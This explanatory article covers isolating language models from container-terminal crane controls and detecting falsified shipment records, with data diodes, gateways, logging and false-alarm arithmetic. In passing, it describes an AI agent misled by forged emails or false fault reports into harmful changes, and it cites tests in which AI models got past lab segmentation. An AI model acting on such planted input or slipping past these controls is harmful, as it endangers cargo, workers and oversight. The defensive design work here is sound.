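An intrusion can also make cargo unusable without moving it. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory whose machines still run after an intrusion but whose temperature and inspection records no customer can trust. A terminal would have much the same problem if it found that an intruder, or its own misled assistant, had been able to alter the readings from refrigerated containers. Even if a shipment of vaccines had stayed cold, the terminal's records could no longer prove it. The buyer would need another measurement, such as one from a temperature logger packed with the vaccines and never connected to the terminal's network.

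## Separating language models from control equipment

A language model can help a container terminal maintain and schedule its cranes without being able to control them. On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published guidance on how to arrange this for critical infrastructure in general. The terminal below illustrates how a port might apply it.

The nine agencies want operators to ask first whether the job needs AI or whether an established tool would do. A fixed temperature alarm on a crane motor may be enough, and a deceptive email cannot affect it. One of the agencies, the NSA (2025), advises adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

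In the guidance's fictional example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the operator hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The listed risk is that a wrong prediction leads the operator to replace equipment too early. A similar model at a terminal might lead staff to replace a good motor or overlook a failing one, but it could not move a crane.

### Four zones and separate logins

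Suppose the terminal divides its computers into four zones. The first is the business network, which holds email, bookings, customs filings and the language model. The second is a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), whose servers exchange data with both sides so that no office computer connects directly to the equipment. The third holds the supervisory systems, including the screens on which staff monitor the yard, and the fourth holds the controllers that run each crane. Firewalls between the zones block every connection that the terminal has not specifically allowed.

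These zones offer little protection if one password gives access to all of them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with three US government departments and the FBI, warns that intruders can use shared logins to cross from office systems to equipment. It advises companies to run separate account systems for the two. Under "zero trust", users and devices are not trusted just because they are inside the network, and designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, but a private terminal could also follow it.

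The guide also recommends that each zone be able to work without the others. If the office network failed, the cranes could then finish the jobs they already had. They would still run out of work, as Maersk's terminals did in 2017, unless staff could plan new moves by hand.

### A vibration reading on its way out

Suppose a sensor on a crane's hoist motor records more vibration than usual. The controller passes the reading to a supervisory server, which sends a copy to a staging server in the buffer zone. The staging server logs the reading and forwards it to the business network, where the language model compares it with repair records and recommends inspecting the bearings.

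The equipment side starts the transfer at every step. The agencies prefer this "push-based" design because the AI system needs no standing access to the control network. A model that fetched the readings itself would need a login and an open connection into that network, and anyone who took over the model's computer could use both.

A firewall can enforce the direction of the transfer, but a mistake in its settings could let data flow the other way. A data diode is safer because its hardware passes data only one way, so even an intruder who controlled the whole business network couldn't send anything back through it.

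This also closes the path through a crane manufacturer's cloud service, provided the manufacturer has no other connection. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on site or without a continuous internet connection, and specifying in the contract when the operator can switch off AI features.

The outgoing data still needs protection. The agencies warn that collected equipment data could help someone plan a more precise attack. The reading may also be wrong, so they recommend training staff to check a model's output against another source, such as a second vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

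If the technician needs to connect to the crane remotely, they should go through a jump host, a specially protected computer in the buffer zone. According to the zero-trust guide, the jump host should be the only entrance for remote access and require a second proof of identity. It can also record each session and limit access to an agreed maintenance period. A maintenance assistant with its own direct login to the crane would bypass these controls.

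### A crane job on its way in

The most practical objection to strict separation is probably that one-way transfer works for maintenance advice but not for a yard planner, which also has to send jobs to the cranes. The agencies do not rule out a return path, but they advise operators to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

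For data leaving the control network, the agencies also accept a "brokered" design, in which an intermediary handles the transfer. A terminal could use the same idea for incoming jobs. Suppose the planner proposes moving the container of batteries from a yard stack to a rail wagon:

1. The planner leaves the job on a gateway in the buffer zone. The gateway accepts only a container number, a current position and a new position, and rejects everything else.
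2. The supervisory system collects the job, so the planner needs no connection to it. Conventional software checks that the container is where the job places it, that the new position is free and that the crane can lift the recorded weight.
3. A yard supervisor sees both positions and approves the move.
4. The controller carries it out within its own limits.

This design is illustrative and has not been tested. The narrow format would block a hidden instruction or a request to raise the crane's speed, since neither fits in the three fields. It would not block a false position that looks valid, so the supervisory system needs its own record of the yard.

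Each account should also have only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. The zero-trust guide applies this even to individual values inside a controller. The account that delivers jobs could then add a move to the queue and read the crane's position, but not change the crane's maximum speed. An assistant with such an account could not switch off a sensor, even if a false fault report misled it into trying.

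The December guidance recommends that AI systems be logged under their own identities, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might see that a container had moved but be unable to tell whether the supervisor or the planner had ordered it.

### Safety decisions and fixed limits

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. The models can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information. AI systems may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. At a terminal, sensors and fixed rules should make safety decisions such as whether a lane is clear of people, whether a load is too heavy and whether the wind is too strong for lifting.

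This advice is narrower than it seems because the agencies use "safety" to mean the physical safety of systems that control equipment. A model that classifies cargo as batteries or resins processes office records, so it arguably makes no safety decision in this sense, even though firefighters may later depend on its classification. A freight company that wants the same protection for dangerous goods would have to adopt its own rule.

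The agencies also call for safe operating limits on equipment. They do not say that the AI system must be unable to change those limits, but the limits are of little use if it can. The zero-trust guide comes closer to this requirement by recommending that companies separate control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder in one cannot disable the other.

A crane's overload cut-out could have its own load sensor and no connection to the planner or the supervisory server. It would then stop an overweight lift even if the manifest and both systems had the wrong weight.

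Engineers sometimes have good reasons to change a limit. The zero-trust guide recommends an engineering review, a safety review and formal approval for any change, with a full backup before and after it. A model's recommendation to raise the hoist speed should go through the same process. This is slow, but a terminal should rarely need to change a crane's limits in a hurry.

### Working without the model

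The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual work. An AI yard planner's fallback could be a simple program that puts each container in the nearest permitted space. The program would probably cause more unnecessary moves than the AI planner, but the terminal would keep working.

The guidance also recommends setting thresholds for switching back to the simple program. Suppose the supervisory system normally rejects 1% of the planner's jobs as impossible, and the terminal switches back if the system rejects more than five jobs in a block of 100. If the errors are independent, this would happen by chance in about one block in 1,900. At 120 moves an hour, that is roughly once every two months, which is tolerable. However, an attack that caused only a few errors would stay below the threshold.

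Manual fallback depends on people who remember how to do the work. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, although they do not measure how quickly. The zero-trust guide recommends testing incident response plans at least once a year, and as part of that test a terminal could run a shift without the planner.

Suddenly cutting off a network may also disrupt equipment that depends on it, which the guide warns could cause a safety incident. The terminal operator therefore needs to decide in advance which connections staff may cut and who can order it. The guide also calls for emergency access, so that a login rule does not lock an engineer out of a crane that is holding a container.

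### Evidence that separation works

Some incidents suggest that segmentation can contain an attack. SecureWorld's *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* describes ransomware that encrypted hotel-management software on cruise ships, while segmentation kept steering and propulsion working. These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how much difference segmentation made, because the ransomware might not have damaged the engine controls even on an unsegmented ship.

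In Booz Allen's October tests, the AI models met every objective despite the laboratory's segmentation. A supervisory server could reach 14 devices, and tighter permissions on it would probably have limited what an intruder could do from there.

CISA and its co-authors acknowledge in the zero-trust guide that segmentation "alone is not foolproof". Someone can carry malicious software across an air gap on a USB stick, misconfigure a virtual network or write a firewall rule that allows too much. Most operational technology networks also lack authentication and encryption, so an intruder who gets past the boundary may be able to imitate normal commands.

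The guide therefore recommends constantly monitoring the points where office and equipment networks meet. It also prioritizes authentication over encryption, because it is more important to verify that a command to a crane controller is genuine than to keep it secret. Encryption could also add delays that matter for equipment.

### Approvals under time pressure

Human approval may become a formality in a busy yard. At 120 moves an hour, one supervisor would have at most 30 seconds to review each one. A supervisor who has approved thousands of correct moves is also likely to approve the next without much thought.

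The agencies recognise part of this problem. They warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and they advise comparing the number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. Suppose one crane job in 10,000 is dangerous, and the checking software flags 99% of dangerous jobs and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 jobs, it would raise about 100 false alarms and one true alarm. The supervisor would see all of them in three and a half days and might reasonably come to expect any alarm to be false.

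Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about ten false alarms for each real one, and would help far more than raising the detection rate from 99% to 100%. These numbers are invented, and the guidance includes no measurement of how often operators approve a bad action. Approval failed for a different reason in the browser-agent tests by Choi and colleagues, where the request did not identify the button the agent was about to click.

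A terminal could use fixed checks to clear routine moves within the yard and require human approval for dangerous goods, containers leaving the terminal and changes to equipment settings. If 2% of moves needed approval (also an invented figure), the supervisor would make about 19 decisions in an eight-hour shift. More of the planner's moves would then go ahead without human approval, so this is acceptable only if the checks and the crane's limits do not depend on the planner. The agencies particularly emphasize involving people in critical operations, which is consistent with reserving the supervisor's attention for those operations.

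### Voluntary advice and binding rules

Neither the December guidance nor the zero-trust guide is law. A terminal that gave a language model direct access to its cranes would be going against their advice, and it might also break legal requirements, such as those in the US Coast Guard's maritime cybersecurity rule and the European Union's NIS2 directive.

| | Coast Guard rule | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
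| Who must comply | US-flagged vessels, port facilities and offshore facilities that need a federal security plan | Organisations in 18 critical sectors, including transport |
| Segmentation | One of the minimum measures | Part of managing risk, with details left to national law |
| Main dates | Incident reporting from 16 July 2025, training by 12 January 2026, and a cybersecurity officer, assessment and plan by 16 July 2027 | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
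| Status in late 2026 | In force, with plans not yet due | Some national laws late, and amendments proposed |

The Coast Guard expected its rule (Federal Register, 2025) to require 3,718 plans for port and offshore facilities and 2,075 for vessels. The rule does not apply to foreign-flagged ships, so the ship that brought the batteries from Shanghai would be exempt if it flew a foreign flag, although the Los Angeles–Long Beach terminal that unloads them would have to comply.

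The rule's strictest requirements may apply to a language model, depending on what the model can do. The rule treats a system as critical if its compromise could cause a transportation security incident, broadly one with major loss of life, environmental damage, or economic or transport disruption. The definition includes business support services and systems that another company runs, so a yard planner in a vendor's cloud could qualify. An agent that can only edit one customer's bookings probably would not qualify. The company's cybersecurity officer makes this judgement in the company's plan, and the company can ask for a waiver or propose an equivalent measure.

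Companies also choose how to segment their networks. The Coast Guard describes its approach as "performance-based", according to The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Releases New Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance Guidance*, meaning that the rule sets the result and the operator picks the method. This suits ports with very different equipment, but makes it harder to predict what inspectors will accept.

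The Coast Guard was still working out the details in 2026. In June, it asked companies not to submit full cybersecurity plans until further notice (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). In August, it announced a new policy office for maritime cybersecurity (U.S. Coast Guard, *ALCOAST 266/26*, 2026). By the end of October, it had issued further guidance on preparing and submitting the plans (Myers, *Washington Waves*, 2026). The July 2027 deadline stands, but the first plans need not include penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. A terminal could therefore have met every deadline so far without showing the Coast Guard how it separates its crane controls from its office network.

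Some vessel operators may not be ready in time for the US Coast Guard's cyber rules. In MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026), the head of BroCoTec, a maritime cybersecurity company, claims that many operators are delaying compliance and calls segmentation alone "a big job". He warns of penalties of up to $43,527. His company benefits if operators hurry, and he doesn't say how many are behind.

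NIS2 covers far more kinds of organisation, but it works through national laws, and several countries were late passing theirs. On 8 July 2026, the European Commission referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice (The Brussels Times, *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures*). In late August, *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the Netherlands had recently completed its legislation, while Ireland's bill was still pending.

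Governments would pay the fines the Commission is seeking, so the fines put no direct pressure on terminals. The NIS2 directive requires organisations to manage cybersecurity risks and report incidents. Any more specific duty for a terminal in Rotterdam or Antwerp to separate its networks would have to come from Dutch or Belgian law. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments that, according to Hunton's *European Commission Refers Four Member States to CJEU Over NIS2 Transposition Delays*, would clarify the rules and make compliance easier for companies.

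### A false manifest in the correct format

A terminal could follow all this advice and still put the batteries in the wrong place if the manifest lists them as resins. The planner's job would pass every check at the gateway and in the supervisory system, and the supervisor would have no reason to refuse it.

Segmentation controls which computers can send a job and what the job can contain, but it doesn't verify the cargo description. The crane's load sensor could catch a weight discrepancy like the one that led police in Costa Rica to the cocaine. It would not help if the factory gave the true weight and lied only about the contents. Finding that lie would require an independent check, such as opening the container.

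## Checking shipment records and watching for tampering

Nobody can open every container to compare its contents with the paperwork. About 60 million packed containers move each year, and shippers declare about 10% of them as dangerous goods, according to NCB Hazcheck's *Detect*, a product page for software that looks for false declarations. Shipping lines therefore screen the text of bookings and inspect a small number of containers. They use this screening every day, so it gives some idea of how well a company can catch false records, although most published results come from the organisations that run or sell it.

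### From a false description to a fire at sea

On 3 January 2019, a fire started among the deck containers of the *Yantian Express* in the Atlantic, according to *Fire in the area of the deck cargo* (2020), a report by the German accident investigators, BSU. gCaptain reports that the investigators narrowed the source to three containers but could not be certain which one because the fire had done too much damage. The most likely source was a container of coconut charcoal falsely declared as coconut pellets. Charcoal can ignite by itself, and it had done so on another container ship, the *MSC Katrina*, in 2015.

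A carrier that knows cargo is dangerous can refuse it, or keep it away from heat and from goods that would make a fire worse. If the cargo is falsely described, the carrier will not know to do any of this before the ship sails. If the cargo then catches fire, the crew may not know what is burning or how to fight the fire.

gCaptain's *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days* takes its headline figure from the insurer Allianz, which also found that misdeclared cargo accounts for about a quarter of cargo-related incidents. The fire count evidently includes small fires, because a statement on the website of the World Shipping Council, the container lines' trade association, puts major ones at roughly one every 60 days.

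### How carriers screen bookings

In September 2025, the World Shipping Council (2025) launched its Cargo Safety Program to find misdeclared and undeclared dangerous goods before loading. The council had set out the design in a request for proposals, *Dangerous Goods Tool for Cargo Screening and Inspections* (2023), and the finished system may differ in some details.

In the design, a customer books space as usual and the carrier sends the booking data, without prices, to a shared screening tool. The tool compares the cargo description with a library of suspicious keywords and checks whether the booking documents are authentic. It also checks the customer's identity, looks up the shipper in a database of verified shippers, and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a manufacturer shipping goods it does not normally make. The carrier runs its own screening at the same time.

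Suppose the factory near Shanghai describes its lithium batteries as resins. The keyword library might not flag the word, but the behaviour check could detect that a battery factory is shipping resins. That check would have less information if the booking named only a forwarder.

When the tool flags a shipment, the carrier can question the shipper or choose an inspection company from an approved list. The inspectors check 18 items, including whether the seal is intact and its number matches the documents, whether the shipper has declared all the dangerous goods, and whether the packing and segregation are correct. They then fit a new seal and make sure its number is in the shipping documents. The carrier reports the result to the tool's operator, which may lead to new keywords or the shipper's suspension from the verified database.

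A group of carrier representatives approves the keyword library, which should make the library harder to poison with one carrier's bad data. But each carrier decides whether to use the process and whether to inspect flagged containers.

The programme builds on Hazcheck Detect, which uses keyword rules and machine learning. NCB Hazcheck's *Hazcheck Detect* explains that the software screens a booking again whenever the data changes, so altering an innocent description the day before loading would not avoid the screen. The software would still read whatever the new description contained.

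### Coverage and results

Carriers with more than 75% of the world's container-ship capacity have joined, according to the World Shipping Council. That figure does not measure how many bookings they screen or how many containers they open.

In June 2026, the council gave the example of a shipment described as "hand tools", which the tool flagged and which turned out to contain tools powered by lithium-ion batteries. World Shipping Council's *Misdeclared dangerous goods remain a persistent threat to shipping and supply chains* (2026) calls this one of "thousands of incidents" that the programme has prevented, but gives no count of alerts or inspections. Most undeclared batteries presumably arrive without burning, so thousands of intercepted shipments would mean far fewer prevented fires. Allianz's latest fire data is for 2025, when the programme had been running for less than four months,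 so it is little evidence of whether the programme reduces fires.

NCB Hazcheck reports that in about 2022, before the programme existed, the software screened some 15 million requests a month and identified about 30,000 suspicious cases. As a result, carriers kept 40 to 50 high-risk containers a week off their ships, or roughly 170 to 220 a month. That is 0.6% to 0.7% of the suspicious cases. The share of correct alerts could be much higher, because a shipper who corrects a false declaration may then be allowed to ship the goods, and because one booking can produce several requests.

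PortNews' *World Shipping Council says 10.36% of inspected cargo units had safety defects* reports that authorities in seven countries found deficiencies in 9,645 of the 93,079 units they inspected in 2025. The deficiencies included poor packing and missing labels, so the rate of false cargo descriptions was presumably lower. More than 160 other members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, reported no results.

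### How dangerous cargo gets past a text screen

A sender can give a dangerous product a plausible, harmless-sounding name. Freight News' *Another shipping major tightens screws on cargo misdeclaration* gives the example of shippers who describe nitric acid as "plant growth regulator". Software that tolerates spelling mistakes would not match this to nitric acid, although the operator could add the phrase to the library once an inspector had discovered the substitution.

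The sender can also try another carrier. Maritime Reporter (2023) describes shippers who cancelled a flagged booking and rebooked elsewhere, while European competition law prevented the first carrier from warning the second. Scott Brown of the National Cargo Bureau points out that carriers share space on each other's ships (Brown, in *World Shipping Council*), so a container that one line refuses could still end up on that line's own ship.

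A shared tool should reduce this problem because the second carrier would probably get the same alert. The US Federal Maritime Commission, which oversees agreements between carriers, also lists an amendment that lets the council's members maintain databases of incidents involving undeclared goods. A sender could still use a carrier that has not joined.

The 2023 design for the verified-shipper database lets a carrier nominate a shipper that has caused no serious incident in the previous two years. A factory whose false declarations nobody has discovered could meet that test, so carriers should not exempt verified shippers from other checks.

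Dangerous cargo can go undeclared even when the sender is honest. An exemption in the international dangerous-goods code lets small lithium batteries travel without a dangerous-goods declaration if they meet certain testing, packaging and capacity requirements, however many are in the container. PortNews' *Global liner group urges IMO to set lithium battery declaration threshold* gives the example of 4,200 laptops, whose batteries could store about 416 kilowatt-hours, as much as three or four electric cars.

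The Maritime Executive's *WSC* describes a 2020 fire in a container of battery-powered flashlights on the *X-Press Godavari*. The container had travelled on deck in 30°C heat, probably in direct sunlight, and it burned for more than three days. The shipper had followed the rules. In September 2026, the World Shipping Council asked the IMO to limit how many batteries can travel this way in one container.

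### Checks that the sender does not control

A text screen relies largely on information from the sender. An independent check confirms a fact through a channel or measurement that the suspected attacker does not control. The check also has to measure the right thing. *Cargo Screening Alone Cannot Solve Undeclared Dangerous Goods Risk* (Thome, 2026) reports a warning from the International Air Transport Association that airports' cargo screening mainly looks for explosives and can miss other dangerous goods.

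The simplest physical check is to weigh the container. International rules require the shipper to provide its verified gross mass before loading, either by weighing the packed container or by adding up the weights of its contents, packing and the empty container. Either way, the figure comes from the shipper's side, so the terminal needs to weigh the container on its own scale to check it independently.

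Suppose a container weighs 20 tonnes and the terminal accepts differences of up to 5% (both figures are invented). The scale would reveal 3.8 tonnes of hidden cocaine, the amount in the Costa Rican plant shipment, but not the 210 kilograms in the Rotterdam wine shipment. Like the crane's load sensor, it would also miss misdescribed cargo if the declared weight was correct. Software could also check whether the weight is plausible for the declared product. Maritime Reporter described this in 2023 as a hope for the future, and a year later Brown listed misdeclared weights among the problems that planned AI models would check for.

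A tracking device can show that a truck has left its planned route or stopped somewhere unexpected. This would probably have helped Global Protection, whose goods ended up in the Bronx. But the Bronx is close to a normal route from Massachusetts to Pennsylvania, so software that flagged only large detours might not have raised an alarm until the trucks stopped. A tracker on the truck also can't locate the goods after thieves move them to another vehicle. A tracker hidden among the goods is better, although thieves can find it or jam its signal, and it doesn't show what is in the boxes.

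Seals show whether someone has opened a container's doors. A photograph at the terminal gate can reveal a broken seal, a different seal number or the wrong truck if the software compares it with details recorded when the shipper packed the container. An intact seal doesn't show whether the shipper packed the right cargo. Thieves may also copy a seal or get into the container without breaking it.

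Calling the buyer can expose a forged change of address, because the buyer can say they didn't request it. The phone number has to come from a contract or another record that predates the request, because thieves also change contact details, as they did in the US register of carriers. Even a call to the right number fails if the person who answers is corrupt or has been deceived by the same story.

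### What an electronic signature proves

Electronic bills of lading can make tampering much easier to detect. The carrier signs the document with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an intruder changes the delivery address after signing, the check fails. A good system also tracks who holds the bill, so two companies cannot both claim the goods with copies of it.

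The signature proves that someone with the carrier's key issued this exact document, but not that the carrier saw the cargo. Carriers often receive a sealed container and write that it is "said to contain" whatever the shipper listed. For the Shanghai shipment, the carrier could therefore issue a valid, unaltered electronic bill for resins while the container was full of batteries.

An attacker who steals the carrier's key or takes over its account can sign a false bill of lading. Even a genuine bill offers little protection if employees let an agent work from an emailed summary, which the signature doesn't cover. The agent's software should retrieve the signed bill, verify it and take the delivery address from it. Any later change of destination should require a new document signed by someone entitled to make the change.

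### Logs, alerts and holds for an agent

Independent checks verify the shipment, but a freight company also needs to know what its agent has done. It should keep a log under the agent's own identity and record, for each action:

- the message or document that prompted the action, with the sender's details from the mail system
- the records the agent read, and which version of each
- the old and new values
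- the rule or employee that approved the change

The log needs to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. The thieves in the Global Protection case removed evidence from the carrier's email, and an intruder who took over an agent could also remove evidence from a log the agent controlled. Network monitoring would not replace this log, because a harmful change made by an authorised agent can look normal on the network.

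The company can use the log to send alerts about unusual destination changes. A new address is more suspicious if the customer has never used it, if the request arrives shortly before pickup, or if the customer's telephone number changed the same week. It would be a strong warning sign if several unrelated customers suddenly started sending goods to the same yard. These rules would not have detected the Global Protection diversion, because the thieves gave the new destination only to the drivers and the company's own records would not have shown the change.

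For valuable loads, such as those worth more than $100,000, the company may want the software to hold any change of destination until someone has checked it. The software should take the value from the original booking, since an attacker who can edit the request could enter a lower one. Thieves who learned the threshold might target loads worth $90,000, so the company could also hold changes to some cheaper loads at random.

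### Undoing the effects of a false record

Suppose a forged email about a flooded warehouse leads an agent to change the Chicago address on Monday. By Thursday, the agent has used the new address in six delivery orders and saved it in a note. Correcting the address would not change the orders or the note.

The company should first stop the agent from using the false address. Then it can search the log for every action that relied on the address, directly or through earlier actions. Provenance tracking, which labels data with its source, would make this search easier. If the log contains only the final changes, employees may have to guess which orders the false address affected.

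The remedy depends on how far each order has gone. Software can cancel an order that is still waiting to be sent, but an employee has to call the trucker about one that has already gone out. If the truck has delivered the goods, somebody has to recover them, which may be impossible after a theft. Restoring Monday's backup would correct the address but also erase four days of legitimate changes, and it would not recall any emails.

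The same search can limit the harm from a false cargo description. If an inspector finds batteries in a container of "resins", the carrier could use its logs to find other containers from the same factory, including those already at sea. It could then warn the ships' crews and ask terminals to isolate the containers.

### Why most alerts may be false

As with the alarms on crane jobs, most alerts about altered shipments will be false if tampering is rare. Suppose someone has altered five of a company's 10,000 shipments, and a detector catches 90% of altered shipments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it catches 4.5 altered shipments and raises about 100 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts are real.

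The share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the fraction of shipments that someone has altered, d is the fraction of those that the detector catches, and f is the fraction of genuine shipments that it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.0005, d is 0.9 and f is 0.01.

A second check of equal quality can help in two ways, depending on how the company combines the results. The table assumes the checks make mistakes independently.

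| When the company acts | Altered shipments caught, out of 5 | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check raises a flag | 4.5 (90%) | 100 | 4% |
| Both checks raise a flag | 4.05 (81%) | 1 | 80% |
| Either check raises a flag | 4.95 (99%) | 199 | 2% |

If staff act only when both checks flag a shipment, they can take each alert seriously, but they miss about one altered shipment in five. If they act when either check flags one, they catch nearly all altered shipments but get about 40 false alarms for each real one. A company might require both flags before canceling an order, but only one before making a quick telephone call.

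If the first check is automatic and the second is a call to the buyer, staff need to make only about 104 calls for the 10,000 shipments. At five minutes each, the calls would take less than nine hours.

IHS Markit (2021) published a real example with a much more common target. Its software searched 100,000 cargo descriptions from bills of lading for military goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. About a third of its alerts were correct (1,142 correct and 2,266 false). The machine-learning part did slightly worse, with 548 correct alerts out of 1,984. The vendor ran the test itself and assumed that every unflagged description was harmless, so the test could not show how many of these goods the software missed.

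Tampering may also be much rarer than five cases in 10,000. If the same two checks covered a million shipments with five altered ones, they would still catch about four but raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 4% of alerts would be real. Companies can increase that share by concentrating on higher-risk shipments, such as those whose destination has just changed.

### When two checks use the same record

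The 80% figure depends on the two checks being independent, which is hard to achieve when freight systems constantly copy data from one another. For example, a thief might change the destination in a booking. One program compares the delivery order with the booking, and another compares the truck's position with a route calculated from the booking. The programs use different technology, but both rely on the altered booking, so neither raises an alarm as the truck drives to the thief's yard.

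Suppose two of the five altered shipments have a false booking of this kind. Both checks miss those two, and together they catch about 2.4 of the other three. The company finds only 49% of the altered shipments, but 71% of its alerts are still real. Staff who judge the system by its alerts would think it was working well, because they never see the shipments it misses.

A shared record can also make false alarms look more convincing. If 50 of the first detector's 100 false alarms come from an outdated address list, a second check that uses the same list will confirm those 50. Only about 7% of the alerts that pass both checks will then be real, and staff may trust them more because both systems flagged them.

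The company can reduce this risk by saving a separate copy of the destination, weight and seal number as soon as the customer confirms them. Neither the agent nor the accounts that edit bookings should be able to change this copy. Later checks can compare the shipment with both the copy and the current booking. A legitimate change would need a new confirmed entry, and the old entry would stay in place.

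The company can test whether the checks are independent by altering the records of some test shipments. It might change only the delivery order on one, only the booking on another, and both on a third, then see which checks raise an alarm. These tests would reveal changes that the checks miss, which a count of everyday alerts cannot show.
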